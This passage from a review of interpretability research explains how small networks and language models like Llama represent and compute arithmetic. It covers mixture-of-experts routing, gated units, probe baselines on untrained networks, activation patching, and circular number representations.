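| Experts, frozen random router | 38.9% | 20.1 |
| Experts, new random scores on every pass | 32.8% | 35.0 |

Frozen routers did about as well as learned ones, but when the choice of experts kept changing, the model did worse than with no experts. Mohamud and colleagues also removed the router's matrix and used eight of the token's activations as the scores. This worked about as well as a learned router, and tokens sent to different experts formed clearer groups in those activations than in others. The rest of the model had apparently learned to produce activations that could serve as routing scores.

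The router in the carry task is frozen, so its weights don't change during training. Routing could still be learned in a broader sense, because an expert selected by random weights could have a consistent role.

### Whether an expert has a job

A more direct test compares the router's choices with the operation each digit needs (adding 7, adding 1 or copying). Smithline and Mascioli measured the match with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the expert gives no information about the operation and 1 if each determines the other.

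On the carry task, the learned routers averaged 0.26 on this measure, with a standard deviation of 0.18, or 0.28 ± 0.20 when the experts had gates. Simulated random assignment gave 0.0008 ± 0.0005. Every network scored well above this chance level, but only some divided the work clearly between experts. In the clearest case, one expert received 88 per cent of the digits that needed 7 added, and another received 87 per cent of those that needed a carried 1.

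Removing experts showed that the networks use this division. Without the expert that handled most of the +7 steps, accuracy on those steps fell by 31 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the carried 1s fell by only 7. With gated experts, the drops were 38 and 6 points.

It is still doubtful that these experts represent operations. The network adds 7 only to the ones digit, so an expert for the first digit of the answer would look exactly like an expert for adding 7. Carries are nearly as hard to separate from position, because 700 of the 777 carries in the task go into the tens digit, and an expert for that digit would receive 90 per cent of them. A router that ignored the digits' values and gave each of the four positions its own expert would score about 0.64 on the same measure, more than twice the average of the trained networks. Smithline and Mascioli acknowledge that random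 assignment is a weak baseline. Routing by position would be a better one.

Another of their experiments gives no sign of a general "add 1" step. They excluded all numbers with a 9 in the tens place from training, so the networks never saw a carry reach the hundreds. On the excluded numbers, networks with experts scored 26.4 per cent and dense networks 24.0 per cent. Since 30 per cent of the numbers need no carry, neither design seems to have extended what it learned about carrying to the hundreds.

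On modular addition, Smithline and Mascioli found no correlation between the router's choices and the structure of the inputs. They conclude that experts specialise only when a task has separate operations. The result would also follow if routers mainly respond to position, because every answer in modular addition comes from the same position. They give no figure for this finding and don't list the properties they compared, so they could have missed a dependence on something less obvious, such as the sum's angle at one frequency.

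The neurons inside these experts were still clearly tuned, with an average Fourier concentration of 0.48, compared with 0.34 in dense networks. Neurons can therefore have a simple description even when the experts containing them do not.

### Learned routing and grokking

Learning the router made networks generalise sooner. On modular addition, networks with a learned router took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples) to generalise, compared with about 33,000 for those with a frozen router. An appendix gives the frozen-router figure as about 30,000 on average, with a median of 27,500. One of the five frozen-router networks was still at chance accuracy when training stopped at 40,000 epochs.

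The comparison with dense networks used more seeds. All 20 networks with learned routers generalised, after a median of 8,400 epochs. Only 12 of the 20 dense networks did, after a median of 26,300.

The speedup from learned routing may not come from specialisation, because dropout, which switches neurons off at random and so gives none a speciality, made dense networks generalise even sooner, at a median of about 2,100 epochs. Smithline and Mascioli suggest that choosing a single expert has a similar regularising effect, which discourages memorisation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a frozen router also limits each input to a single expert, and those networks were about as slow as dense ones. Something about the learned choices must matter, but it may not be interpretable. With gated experts, learning the router brought no speedup.

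### Gates and single neurons

A gated linear unit, or GLU, changes what each neuron computes. Instead of applying an activation function to one weighted sum, it forms two weighted sums, applies the function to one of them and multiplies the results:

$$\text{GLU}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big]$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of one list by the matching entry of the other. The first factor is the gate, which scales the second factor, or blocks it when the gate is near zero. Gates don't shift work to attention as experts do. When Smithline and Mascioli removed the feedforward block, gated networks without experts scored 9.7 per cent on the carry task, about the same as dense networks.

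Gates affect how easy single neurons are to interpret. Smithline and Mascioli averaged each neuron's activity over all input pairs with the same sum modulo 113, then calculated the Fourier concentration of the result. They did the same for the principal components, the directions across neurons along which activity varies most.

| Feedforward block | Average for single neurons | Strongest direction | Variance in ten directions |
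|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.34 | 0.41 | 85.8% |
| Gated | 0.17 | 0.49 | 100.0% |
| Experts | 0.48 | 0.49 | 97.7% |
| Gated experts | 0.16 | 0.46 | 98.2% |

Single neurons are about half as concentrated in a gated network as in a dense one, but the strongest directions are at least as concentrated. In the gated networks, ten directions contain nearly all the variation of 340 neurons, so the pattern is simple but doesn't line up with individual neurons. A similar analysis of the weights gave a concentration of 0.38, also much higher than for the neurons' activity.

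The multiplication itself appears to cause the drop. In one gated network, the gates had an average concentration of 0.36 and the other factors 0.37, but their products had only 0.22. Multiplying two waves explains how this can happen:

$$\cos(\omega_j s)\cos(\omega_k s)=\tfrac12\cos\big((\omega_j-\omega_k)s\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big((\omega_j+\omega_k)s\big)$$

If one factor has frequency 5 and the other has frequency 12, their product has equal amounts of frequencies 7 and 17. Its concentration is therefore 0.5, although each factor's is 1. The waves multiplied in real neurons are less regular, so their products can spread over more frequencies. W_down can still combine many neurons so that the unwanted waves cancel, much as errors cancel in the two-layer networks that He and colleagues studied.

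The difference between 0.17 and 0.34 is less certain than it looks, since the standard deviations over five seeds are 0.12 and 0.13. One dense network scored 0.09, close to the roughly 0.08 expected from random numbers, and the other four averaged about 0.40. Two of the five dense networks had not generalised by the end of training, which probably explains the outlier. Leaving that network out would make the effect of gates larger. The comparison between plain and gated experts is clearer, because the plain ones varied very little (0.48 ± 0.01).

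Smithline and Mascioli overstate the result a little when they write that the gated neurons have no frequency tuning, because the neurons' concentration of 0.17 is about twice the random level. The concentration of the strongest directions is only about one half, so even these mix several frequencies. Linear probes recovered the task information perfectly, but nobody removed individual frequencies from the gated networks the way Nanda and colleagues did with their transformer. The evidence therefore shows that the waves are present and decodable, but not which of them the network needs.

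### Modules with known jobs

The carry task doesn't specify how many experts there should be or what each should do. Earlier researchers built tasks in which the ideal division of work among experts is known, so they could measure how close training comes to it.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules in ordinary networks without routers. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a mask that deletes as many weights as possible while keeping one chosen skill. When a network had to both add and multiply modulo 100, the masks for the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than at the input and output, so the network had partly separated the operations.

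Their other test asked for two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. A feedforward network learned addition twice, although using the same weights for both would have been more efficient. When it kept only the weights needed for a + b, it got 100 per cent of those sums right but 1 per cent of the c + d sums, the same as guessing. When those weights were deleted instead, it got 94 per cent of the c + d sums right but only 20 per cent of the a + b sums. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the numbers enter and leave the network than on whether the operation is the same. A part of a network can therefore have a clear job without being the only part that adds.

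Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, added learned module selection. In their simplest task, the network receives two numbers and a label c, and must return

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

Each label has its own pair of coefficients, called a rule, and there are as many modules as rules. Ideally, each module would learn one rule. The researchers trained about 20,000 models on this task and on related ones for attention and recurrent networks. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32.

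Mittal and colleagues compared four designs: a single large network, modules selected using all the inputs, modules selected using the label alone, and modules assigned to the correct rules by hand. The hand-assigned modules performed best in 61 per cent of the comparisons, so specialisation helped. Learned selection matched modules to rules better than random selection did, but the match was far from perfect and got worse as the number of rules grew. Some modules were never active, while others covered several rules. These problems persisted even when the selector received only the label, which contained everything it needed. All the modules could contribute in varying proportions, so the results may not carry over exactly to routers that pick a single expert.

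In *Attention for Compositional Modularity*, Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) made the task harder by chaining two operations, as in sin(0.12 + 0.48). An attention mechanism selected a module for each step from a pool of 30, and the test used pairs of operations that had not occurred together in training. The model specialised reliably and handled the new pairs well only in a version that was given information about which input specified the current operation.

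The difficulty seems to lie largely in selecting the modules. When Ostapenko and colleagues supplied modules that already performed each operation perfectly, the other selection methods still failed to match modules to operations reliably. They also tried every sequence of modules in the trained networks, and the best one gave very small errors. That result is harder to interpret because 30 modules and two steps allow 900 sequences. If they chose the best sequence separately for each example, one of the 900 answers would often be close to the right number by luck.

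These experiments make it less surprising that expert roles varied so much between seeds in the carry task. The network has to learn the operations and the routing at the same time, and a poor early division of inputs among experts can persist because each expert improves on the inputs it already receives. Smithline and Mascioli give the same explanation for their results.

### Routers in language models

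Studies of language models disagree about whether experts have meanings, partly because they look for different kinds of meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning. They gave DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer and selects eight, about 1,000 pairs of sentences, with each pair sharing a word. Corrected for chance, the overlap in the experts used was greater when the word had the same sense in both sentences. The difference was larger than in the earlier Mixtral models, but those have far fewer experts, so the number of experts alone could explain this.

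This shows that routing carries information about meaning, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any one expert. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tried to do so by having a language model describe each expert from the texts where it had the largest effect. Another model then used the description to identify texts that activate the expert, usually with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.8. Many descriptions were narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

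Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences from the descriptions of 30 experts. Each expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word in the sentences written for it. In 80 per cent of cases on sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it. This is a good test of the descriptions because the sentences were new. The researchers call the evidence causal, but they measured contributions to the output without removing any experts, so it doesn't show that the model needs those experts to predict the words.

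Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are more sceptical. They argue that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of the activations, because routers respond to that geometry. In deeper layers, input texts on unrelated subjects sometimes activated nearly the same experts. The two findings are compatible, since an expert that closes brackets could be active in texts on any subject.

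*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) proposes a larger unit: the sequence of experts that a token passes through. In one model, a colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python code. In another, tokens with the same path through nine layers often had related meanings, even across languages. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one must have had similar activations in every layer. We should therefore expect some similarity in meaning.

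Ye and colleagues split a model's activations into the part the router can read and the part that cannot affect its choice, then grouped tokens by each part. Both kinds of group were easy to interpret. Samples of ten tokens contained an average of 4.3 different tokens when grouped by the part the router reads, and 1.1 when grouped by the rest. Routing in that model therefore seems to depend more on a token's function than on its identity, even though single experts respond to unrelated things.

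## Intermediate results that can be read out but are not used

Smithline and Mascioli did not determine which of the decodable waves their gated networks need. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied a small transformer on a task whose textbook solution has definite intermediate results. This let them look for each result with a probe and then check whether the output depends on it.

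### One digit of a number in another base

The network receives a number N, a base B and a position D. It must give the digit at that position when N is written in base B, counting positions from the right and starting at 0. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The textbook formula is:

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

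Dividing by the power moves the wanted digit to the ones place. Rounding down removes the digits to its right, and taking the remainder removes those to its left. For N = 255 and B = 16, the steps are:

| Step | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 16 to the power D | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| Quotient, 255 divided by the power | 255 | 15.94 | 0.996 |
| Quotient rounded down | 255 | 15 | 0 |
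| Remainder after division by 16 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The transformer has 10 layers and 384 activations at each position. Its prompt consists of the letter N and three digits, the letter B and two digits, the letter D and one digit, and a marker showing that the answer comes next. The transformer reads the prompt one character at a time, then writes the answer as two decimal digits, such as 15 or 00.

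The numbers run from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. For the test, Darade and Thorat held back every pairing of 100 of the numbers with five of the bases. In training, the network still saw those numbers in other bases and those bases with other numbers. It got an average of 99.83 per cent of the test prompts right over three seeds.

### Decoding the textbook steps

Darade and Thorat trained linear probes on the activations at every position and layer (0 to 9). They also used linear regression to predict each quantity directly from N, B and D, to check whether simple correlations with the inputs explained the probes' success. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²).

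| Quantity | Where the probe did best | Probe | Regression on N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | D's digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Quotient rounded down | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | First answer digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The power is easiest to decode in the first layer, the quotient two layers later and the answer at the end, where the network is about to write its second digit. The textbook method calculates them in the same order. The regression does much worse than the probes. These results are consistent with the network calculating the power and the quotient at D's position and passing the result to the output, but they do not show that it does so.

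However, the regression is a weak baseline. It uses only three numbers and cannot multiply them, while a probe uses 384 activations that may already contain many combinations of the inputs. A better baseline is the same probe run on an untrained network of the same design.

### The same probes on untrained networks

When Darade and Thorat did this, they could already decode much of the power and the quotient, in some cases nearly as well as after training. To measure the effect of training, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score it closed. For the quotient at D's digit, training closed the most at layer 6, an average of 33 per cent of the gap. Closing a third of the gap would raise an untrained score of 0.90, for instance, only to 0.93. Training closed 98 per cent of the gap for the power in layer 0 and 89 per cent for the answer in the last layer,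 although even a large share can be a small improvement if the untrained score was already high.

An untrained network can score well on the power because there are so few cases to tell apart. D's digit comes after N and B in the test prompts, so even random attention mixes their digits into the activations at D's digit. The probe data contained only ten bases, which allow fewer than 60 combinations of base and position. A probe may therefore be able to learn a separate value for each combination, as it can with random embeddings, even though the network has not calculated a power.

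The quotient score can also be high without any division. At position 0 the quotient is N itself, which can be as large as 999, but at other positions it is usually much smaller, so most of the variance comes from position 0. Over the task's full range of numbers and bases, a readout that ignored the base and gave N at position 0 and one fixed value for each other position would have an R² of about 0.98. The probe's 0.96 therefore shows that D's position contains information about N, but it is poor evidence that the network has divided N by anything.

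Probes often score well on untrained networks outside arithmetic too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that probes on an untrained language model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks about comparing numbers, probably because the probe learned a value for each number from its token. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the scores stayed below 0.56. A probe can therefore pass a random-label control even when the information was available before the model was trained.

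In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied a network trained to design molecules and rewarded for making them drug-like. Drug-likeness could be decoded from its activations, but the score for an untrained network was within 0.005 of the score for the trained one. Rewarding drug-likeness during training had therefore not made it noticeably easier to decode.

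*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The test applies the same probe to several randomly initialised copies of a network and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{1+\text{number of random copies}}$$

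Probes on BERT, an early language model, predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. The formula also requires at least 19 copies for p to get down to 0.05. Darade and Thorat had one untrained network for each of their three seeds, which is enough to show that the baseline is high but too few for this test.

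A trained network may use information even if that information can also be read out accurately from an untrained network. Zhong and Andreas's networks, for example, learned modular addition by using what random layers happened to provide. Darade and Thorat had to intervene on the network to find out whether the quotient affects the answer.

### Blocking attention to D

The output positions can get information from D's position only through attention, either directly or through another position. Darade and Thorat blocked the direct route in selected layers and left everything else unchanged.

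| Layers in which the output cannot attend to D's digit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The 32 per cent accuracy that remains when every layer is blocked is about what one would expect if the network used N and B but picked the digit's position at random, since most prompts in the task have only three or four possible positions.

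The output depends most on what attention in layer 1 reads from D's position, which is the activations after layer 0, before the quotient is easiest to decode. The network still got 91 per cent of answers right with this route blocked in layers 2 to 9. Accuracy was higher with the route blocked only in layers 0 to 2 than with it blocked in every layer, so later layers can partly compensate when the early ones are blocked.

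Darade and Thorat write that this pattern is hard to reconcile with an output that mainly reads quotients. The timing alone doesn't show whether the output does so, though, because probes could already decode the quotient well from the earlier layers. The pattern would also fit an output that reads the power, which is easiest to decode after layer 0.

### Replacing what the output reads

Darade and Thorat used activation patching to find out what the output reads from D's position. They ran the network on a second prompt, the donor, and saved the keys and values from D's position. They then ran the original prompt, but substituted the donor's keys and values whenever the output positions attended to D's digit. The activations at D's position stayed the same, so the patch changed only the information passing directly from D to the output.

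They first patched layer 1 alone, using donors with the same number and base but a different position. The network then gave the donor's answer in 68 per cent of cases and kept the original answer in 25 per cent. It gave the donor's answer in about 80 per cent of cases for two seeds and 43 per cent for the third, so layer 1 carries much, but not all, of the relevant information.

The more informative experiment patched all ten layers and used donors that differed in only one of the three inputs. Suppose the original prompt asks for position 1 of 255 in base 16, where the answer is 15. For each kind of donor, the table gives an example, the answer expected if the output used the donor's quotient, and the results over all of Darade and Thorat's test prompts.

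| Donor differs in | Example | Donor's quotient | Expected answer if the output uses it | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100, base 16, position 1 | 6.25 | 06 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 255, base 10, position 1 | 25.5 | 09 | 100% | 0% |
| D | 255, base 16, position 2 | 0.996 | 00 | 0% | 99.84% |

In the second row, the expected answer is 09 because the output would be computed from a quotient of 25.5 and the original prompt's base, 16. Rounding 25.5 down gives 25, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 16. The network gave neither 09 nor the donor's own answer, 05.

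Changing D alone would have altered the answer whether the route carried the quotient or just the position, so the third row cannot distinguish between them, but the first two rows can. A quotient depends on N and, at every position except 0, on B, yet replacing either had no effect on any answer. The second row is also evidence against the output using the power, which would have changed from 16 to 10.

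The route from D to the output therefore carries the requested position. An observer can also decode the power and the quotient at D's digit, but the output does not use either of them from there. A smaller, five-layer network gave the same result. It kept the original answer whenever the donor differed only in N or B, and gave the donor's answer 99.87 per cent of the time when the donor differed in D.

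Patching can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it often produces combinations of activations that never occur naturally, and that these can activate pathways the network does not normally use. This could have affected the third row, where the answer changed. It is less likely to have affected the first two, since an abnormal pathway would have had to leave every answer unchanged. A more plausible worry there is that D's position supplies a backup copy of the quotient, which has no effect while the output can be computed from information elsewhere.

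### A smaller set of connections

To see where N, B and D come together, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output for a small set of attention connections that would be enough to do the task. For each pair of positions, they blocked attention from one to the other in more and more layers, starting with layer 0, and kept the connection if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points at first and continued to fall. They then repeated the search with each position that supplied a connection as a new target.

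The result kept about a fifth of the candidate connections, counting each layer separately. With the other candidate connections into those positions blocked, the network still got 93.40 per cent of the test prompts right. Ignoring layers, the three seeds shared 17 of the 18 connections that appeared in any of them:

- N's digits go directly to both output positions.
- B's tens digit goes to its ones digit, which goes to both output positions.
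- D's digit goes to both output positions.
- The first output position also passes information to the second.

The remaining connections mostly link the letters N, B and D to the digits that follow them. None brings N or B to D's digit, so this reduced network cannot compute the quotient there. It is still accurate enough that a backup quotient at D's digit is probably unimportant, although the missing connections may account for some of the 6.4 points of accuracy it lost. The search would also have missed a backup that made no difference when blocked on its own.

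Darade and Thorat repeated the search with stricter and looser thresholds, 27 times in all. They did not consistently find any connection that combined the three inputs before the output. They note that the search shows only that the connections it found are sufficient, so other sets, including smaller ones, may work equally well.

The experiment does not show that the network avoids the textbook method altogether. N, B and D all reach the output positions, where the network still has several layers to combine them. It could calculate a power and a quotient there, or do something different. Darade and Thorat did not analyze this final computation, and they limit their claim to the route they tested. Their title is broader than that claim unless "computed" means, as they define it, that the network uses a quantity to form its answer.

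They suggest why D's position might contain more information than is needed to produce the output. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that help the output positions combine N, B and D also act on whatever information is present at D's digit. Some of the decodable structure there could be a side effect of this sharing. This would be easier to assess if researchers first worked out how the output positions produce the answer.

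Sharma and colleagues similarly found that probes could partly decode the number of open brackets in their bracket-matching transformers, but that removing the directions those probes used had almost no effect on accuracy. Other interventions suggested that the same information helps direct attention, so the networks may still use it.

### A network that may use its intermediate steps

Some networks do seem to depend on intermediate results that probes can decode. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow a closed chain of 16 numbered points. Each prompt lists the chain's links in random order, then gives a starting point and a number of steps. In one example, the network starts at 3, passes through 11, 6 and 2, and must answer 9. The chain changes with every prompt, so a probe cannot find the intermediate points by learning one fixed value for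 each token.

The main network sends its activations through the same block of four layers eight times. On eight-step problems, in all three seeds that Sesodia and colleagues examined, the intermediate points became decodable in order, roughly one per pass. The researchers then copied in the activations at the answer positions from a prompt with the same chain but a different starting point. When they did this after the second pass, two of the three networks always gave the other prompt's answer. The third did so only when the activations were copied after the sixth pass.

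Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the network uses the intermediate points. But this test would give the same result if the copied activations contained only the other starting point, or an answer the network had already found. In a stricter test, they copied activations from a prompt with a different chain. If these activations represent the current point, the network should continue from that point along the original chain, but only one of five networks did.

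## Addition in language models

Unlike most of those networks, a language model can continue from an intermediate result copied in from a different problem. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The paper traces the addition to an "addition module" in layer 18.

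In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of directions at the last position of the prompt that carry the numbers and their sum, separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They then copied activations along these directions from one task to another. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made a question about months produce February about as often as the model gets such questions right on its own. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, gave the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. When activations came from month questions that share the answer March but have sums of 3 and 15, the plain sums produced different numbers, so the activations carried the sum rather than the month.

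The model also places the months on a circle, but it does not appear to find the answer by rotating around that circle. At the final position, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. The model is also poor at adding modulo 7, 12 or 24 when asked to do so directly.

### Several circles for one number

Llama also represents numbers on circles, but the periods of these circles are less arbitrary than in the small networks, where the frequencies depended on the seed. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, where the period is how far you count before the wave repeats. These periods suit decimal notation. For example, the number 17 is at position 1 on the circle with period 2, position 2 on the circle with period 5, position 7 on the circle with period 10, and position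 17 on the circle with period 100.

The module adds on each circle separately:

| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The model therefore does ordinary addition by doing several modular additions at once. As in the transformer that adds modulo 113, the extra circles help separate neighbouring answers. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity.

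Those two neurons belong to a set of 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in layer 18's feedforward block. Feucht and colleagues selected these neurons because they write strongly to the directions that carry the sum. They did not select for periodicity, yet the neurons fell into groups that each had one period and wrote to the circle with that period. Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Zeroing all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86 per cent, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the set of 28 is missing some neurons with long periods.

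The block is gated, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor varies with the starting month, day or hour and the other varies with the number to be added. These neurons can form the products of waves that rotation requires. On plain addition problems, however, both factors in every neuron respond to both numbers, so it is harder to see what each contributes.

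### How much the circles explain

Feucht and colleagues tested the circles themselves by moving the model's position on every relevant circle to match a different sum. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The model generally gave the month that matched the new sum, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". Activations that large could affect the model in ways that normal ones don't. The copying experiments used natural activations, but the directions they copied may contain information beyond what is in the circles. The evidence that the model uses the sum is therefore stronger than the evidence that the circles alone represent it.

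Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found another sign that something is missing. They asked the same model which month falls up to 95 months after a given one, and it got 36.3 per cent right. They then added a small set of weights and trained them, without using the answers, to make the circles for the starting month and the number of months closer to perfect. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 71.9 per cent from training on correct answers. But copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3 per cent, and copying random directions had just as little effect.

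Training on the circles must therefore have improved something else as well, perhaps the step from the sum to the month. The original model was always right when the sum was 12 or less and so did not wrap around the year. Feucht and colleagues found that when the model named the wrong month, its activations still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of their copying experiments. They did not study how the model turns sums into months.

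### A helix and separate digits

Earlier work had found similar circles in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activations for a number a with nine functions:

$$h(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top},\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

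The matrix C, which they fit to the model, turns the nine values into activations. The first function is a straight line, and the others form four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

They tested it in GPT-J by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activations at that number with fitted values for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's score at the layer where each method worked best.

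| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Actual activations for the right number | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 |
| Nine directions with the most variance | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86 per cent of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so this result doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable functions. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations altogether. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions with the most variance, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

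In GPT-J, attention brings the two helices to the last position. The feedforward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to score the answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of the 4,587 most influential neurons with waves in a, b and a + b, plus straight lines. The fitted inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones. They could not isolate the step that creates the sum's helix. They call GPT-J's method Clock, but the work on small transformers showed that finding waves in a + b does not distinguish Clock from Pizza.

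Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. This led them to train a probe for each digit that reads its value as a position on a circle. On 200 numbers left out of training, the probes recovered every digit in 91 per cent of cases for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B. In bases 9 and 11, where these numbers also have up to four digits, the figure was at most 12 per cent.

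These digit circles overlap with the helix. The circle for the last digit is the circle of 10, and the tens digit gives a rough position on the circle of 100.

Levy and Geva then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle in Llama, which should turn 375 into 325, for example, and asked the model to add 0. It gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit. An edit that treated numbers as points on a straight line succeeded in less than 1 per cent. With the circular edit, the answer was close in about half the cases, for example with the edited digit off by one. That is a loose standard for the hundreds digit, since up to a fifth of the numbers below 1,000 would qualify. Levy and Geva raise the possibility that the model also stores the number elsewhere, in which case some failures would be expected because the edit leaves those copies unchanged.

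### Periodic patterns without readable digits

A periodic spectrum is much weaker evidence than these interventions. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model it examined, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appeared in older word embeddings and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

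They also prove that a peak doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder. Suppose an embedding gives each number a single value, its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. If B is 0, the value is the last digit. If B is 1, then 37, 46 and 55 all have the value 10, so the value doesn't determine the last digit. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases, because the added term shifts the average for every last digit equally.

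Trained models showed the same difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. They scored at chance on the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM had a larger period-10 peak. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, the transformer's peaks remained, but probes could no longer read the last digit.

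Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from such spectra. That seems unfair, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and measured how much the model's performance fell.

Fu and colleagues' experiments also show that ordinary addition doesn't always lead networks to learn waves. They trained models on addition alone. Splitting each number into several three-digit tokens turns ordinary addition into modular addition, because every token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and models trained this way developed circular representations. When each number fitted into one token, the representations depended on the training method.

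### Neurons as separate rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) gives a very different account of arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It concludes that these models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each favour some answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal inputs. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them favour 158.

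To find such neurons in Llama 3 8B, the researchers first used activation patching to choose the 200 most influential neurons in each of the 16 later layers, separately for each operation. They then assigned rules in three steps:

1. They recorded a neuron's activity for every pair of inputs. For rules about results, they multiplied this by how much the neuron raises the correct answer's score.
2. They listed the input pairs with the highest values.
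3. They compared this list with the pairs that satisfy a rule, and assigned the rule if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent.

This matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The researchers had defined the types of rule by looking at activity patterns, and a neuron has many chances to match one, so the percentage alone does not show that the rules describe what the neurons do.

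Ablation provides better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons assigned to a rule reduced accuracy on problems that satisfy the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. Nikankin and colleagues also used the rules to predict which neurons matter for a particular problem. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons assigned to other rules. The labels therefore give some information about when each neuron matters, although a different description of the same neurons could lead to similar predictions.

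On average, problems the model got wrong had more neurons with matching rules than problems it got right, but these neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

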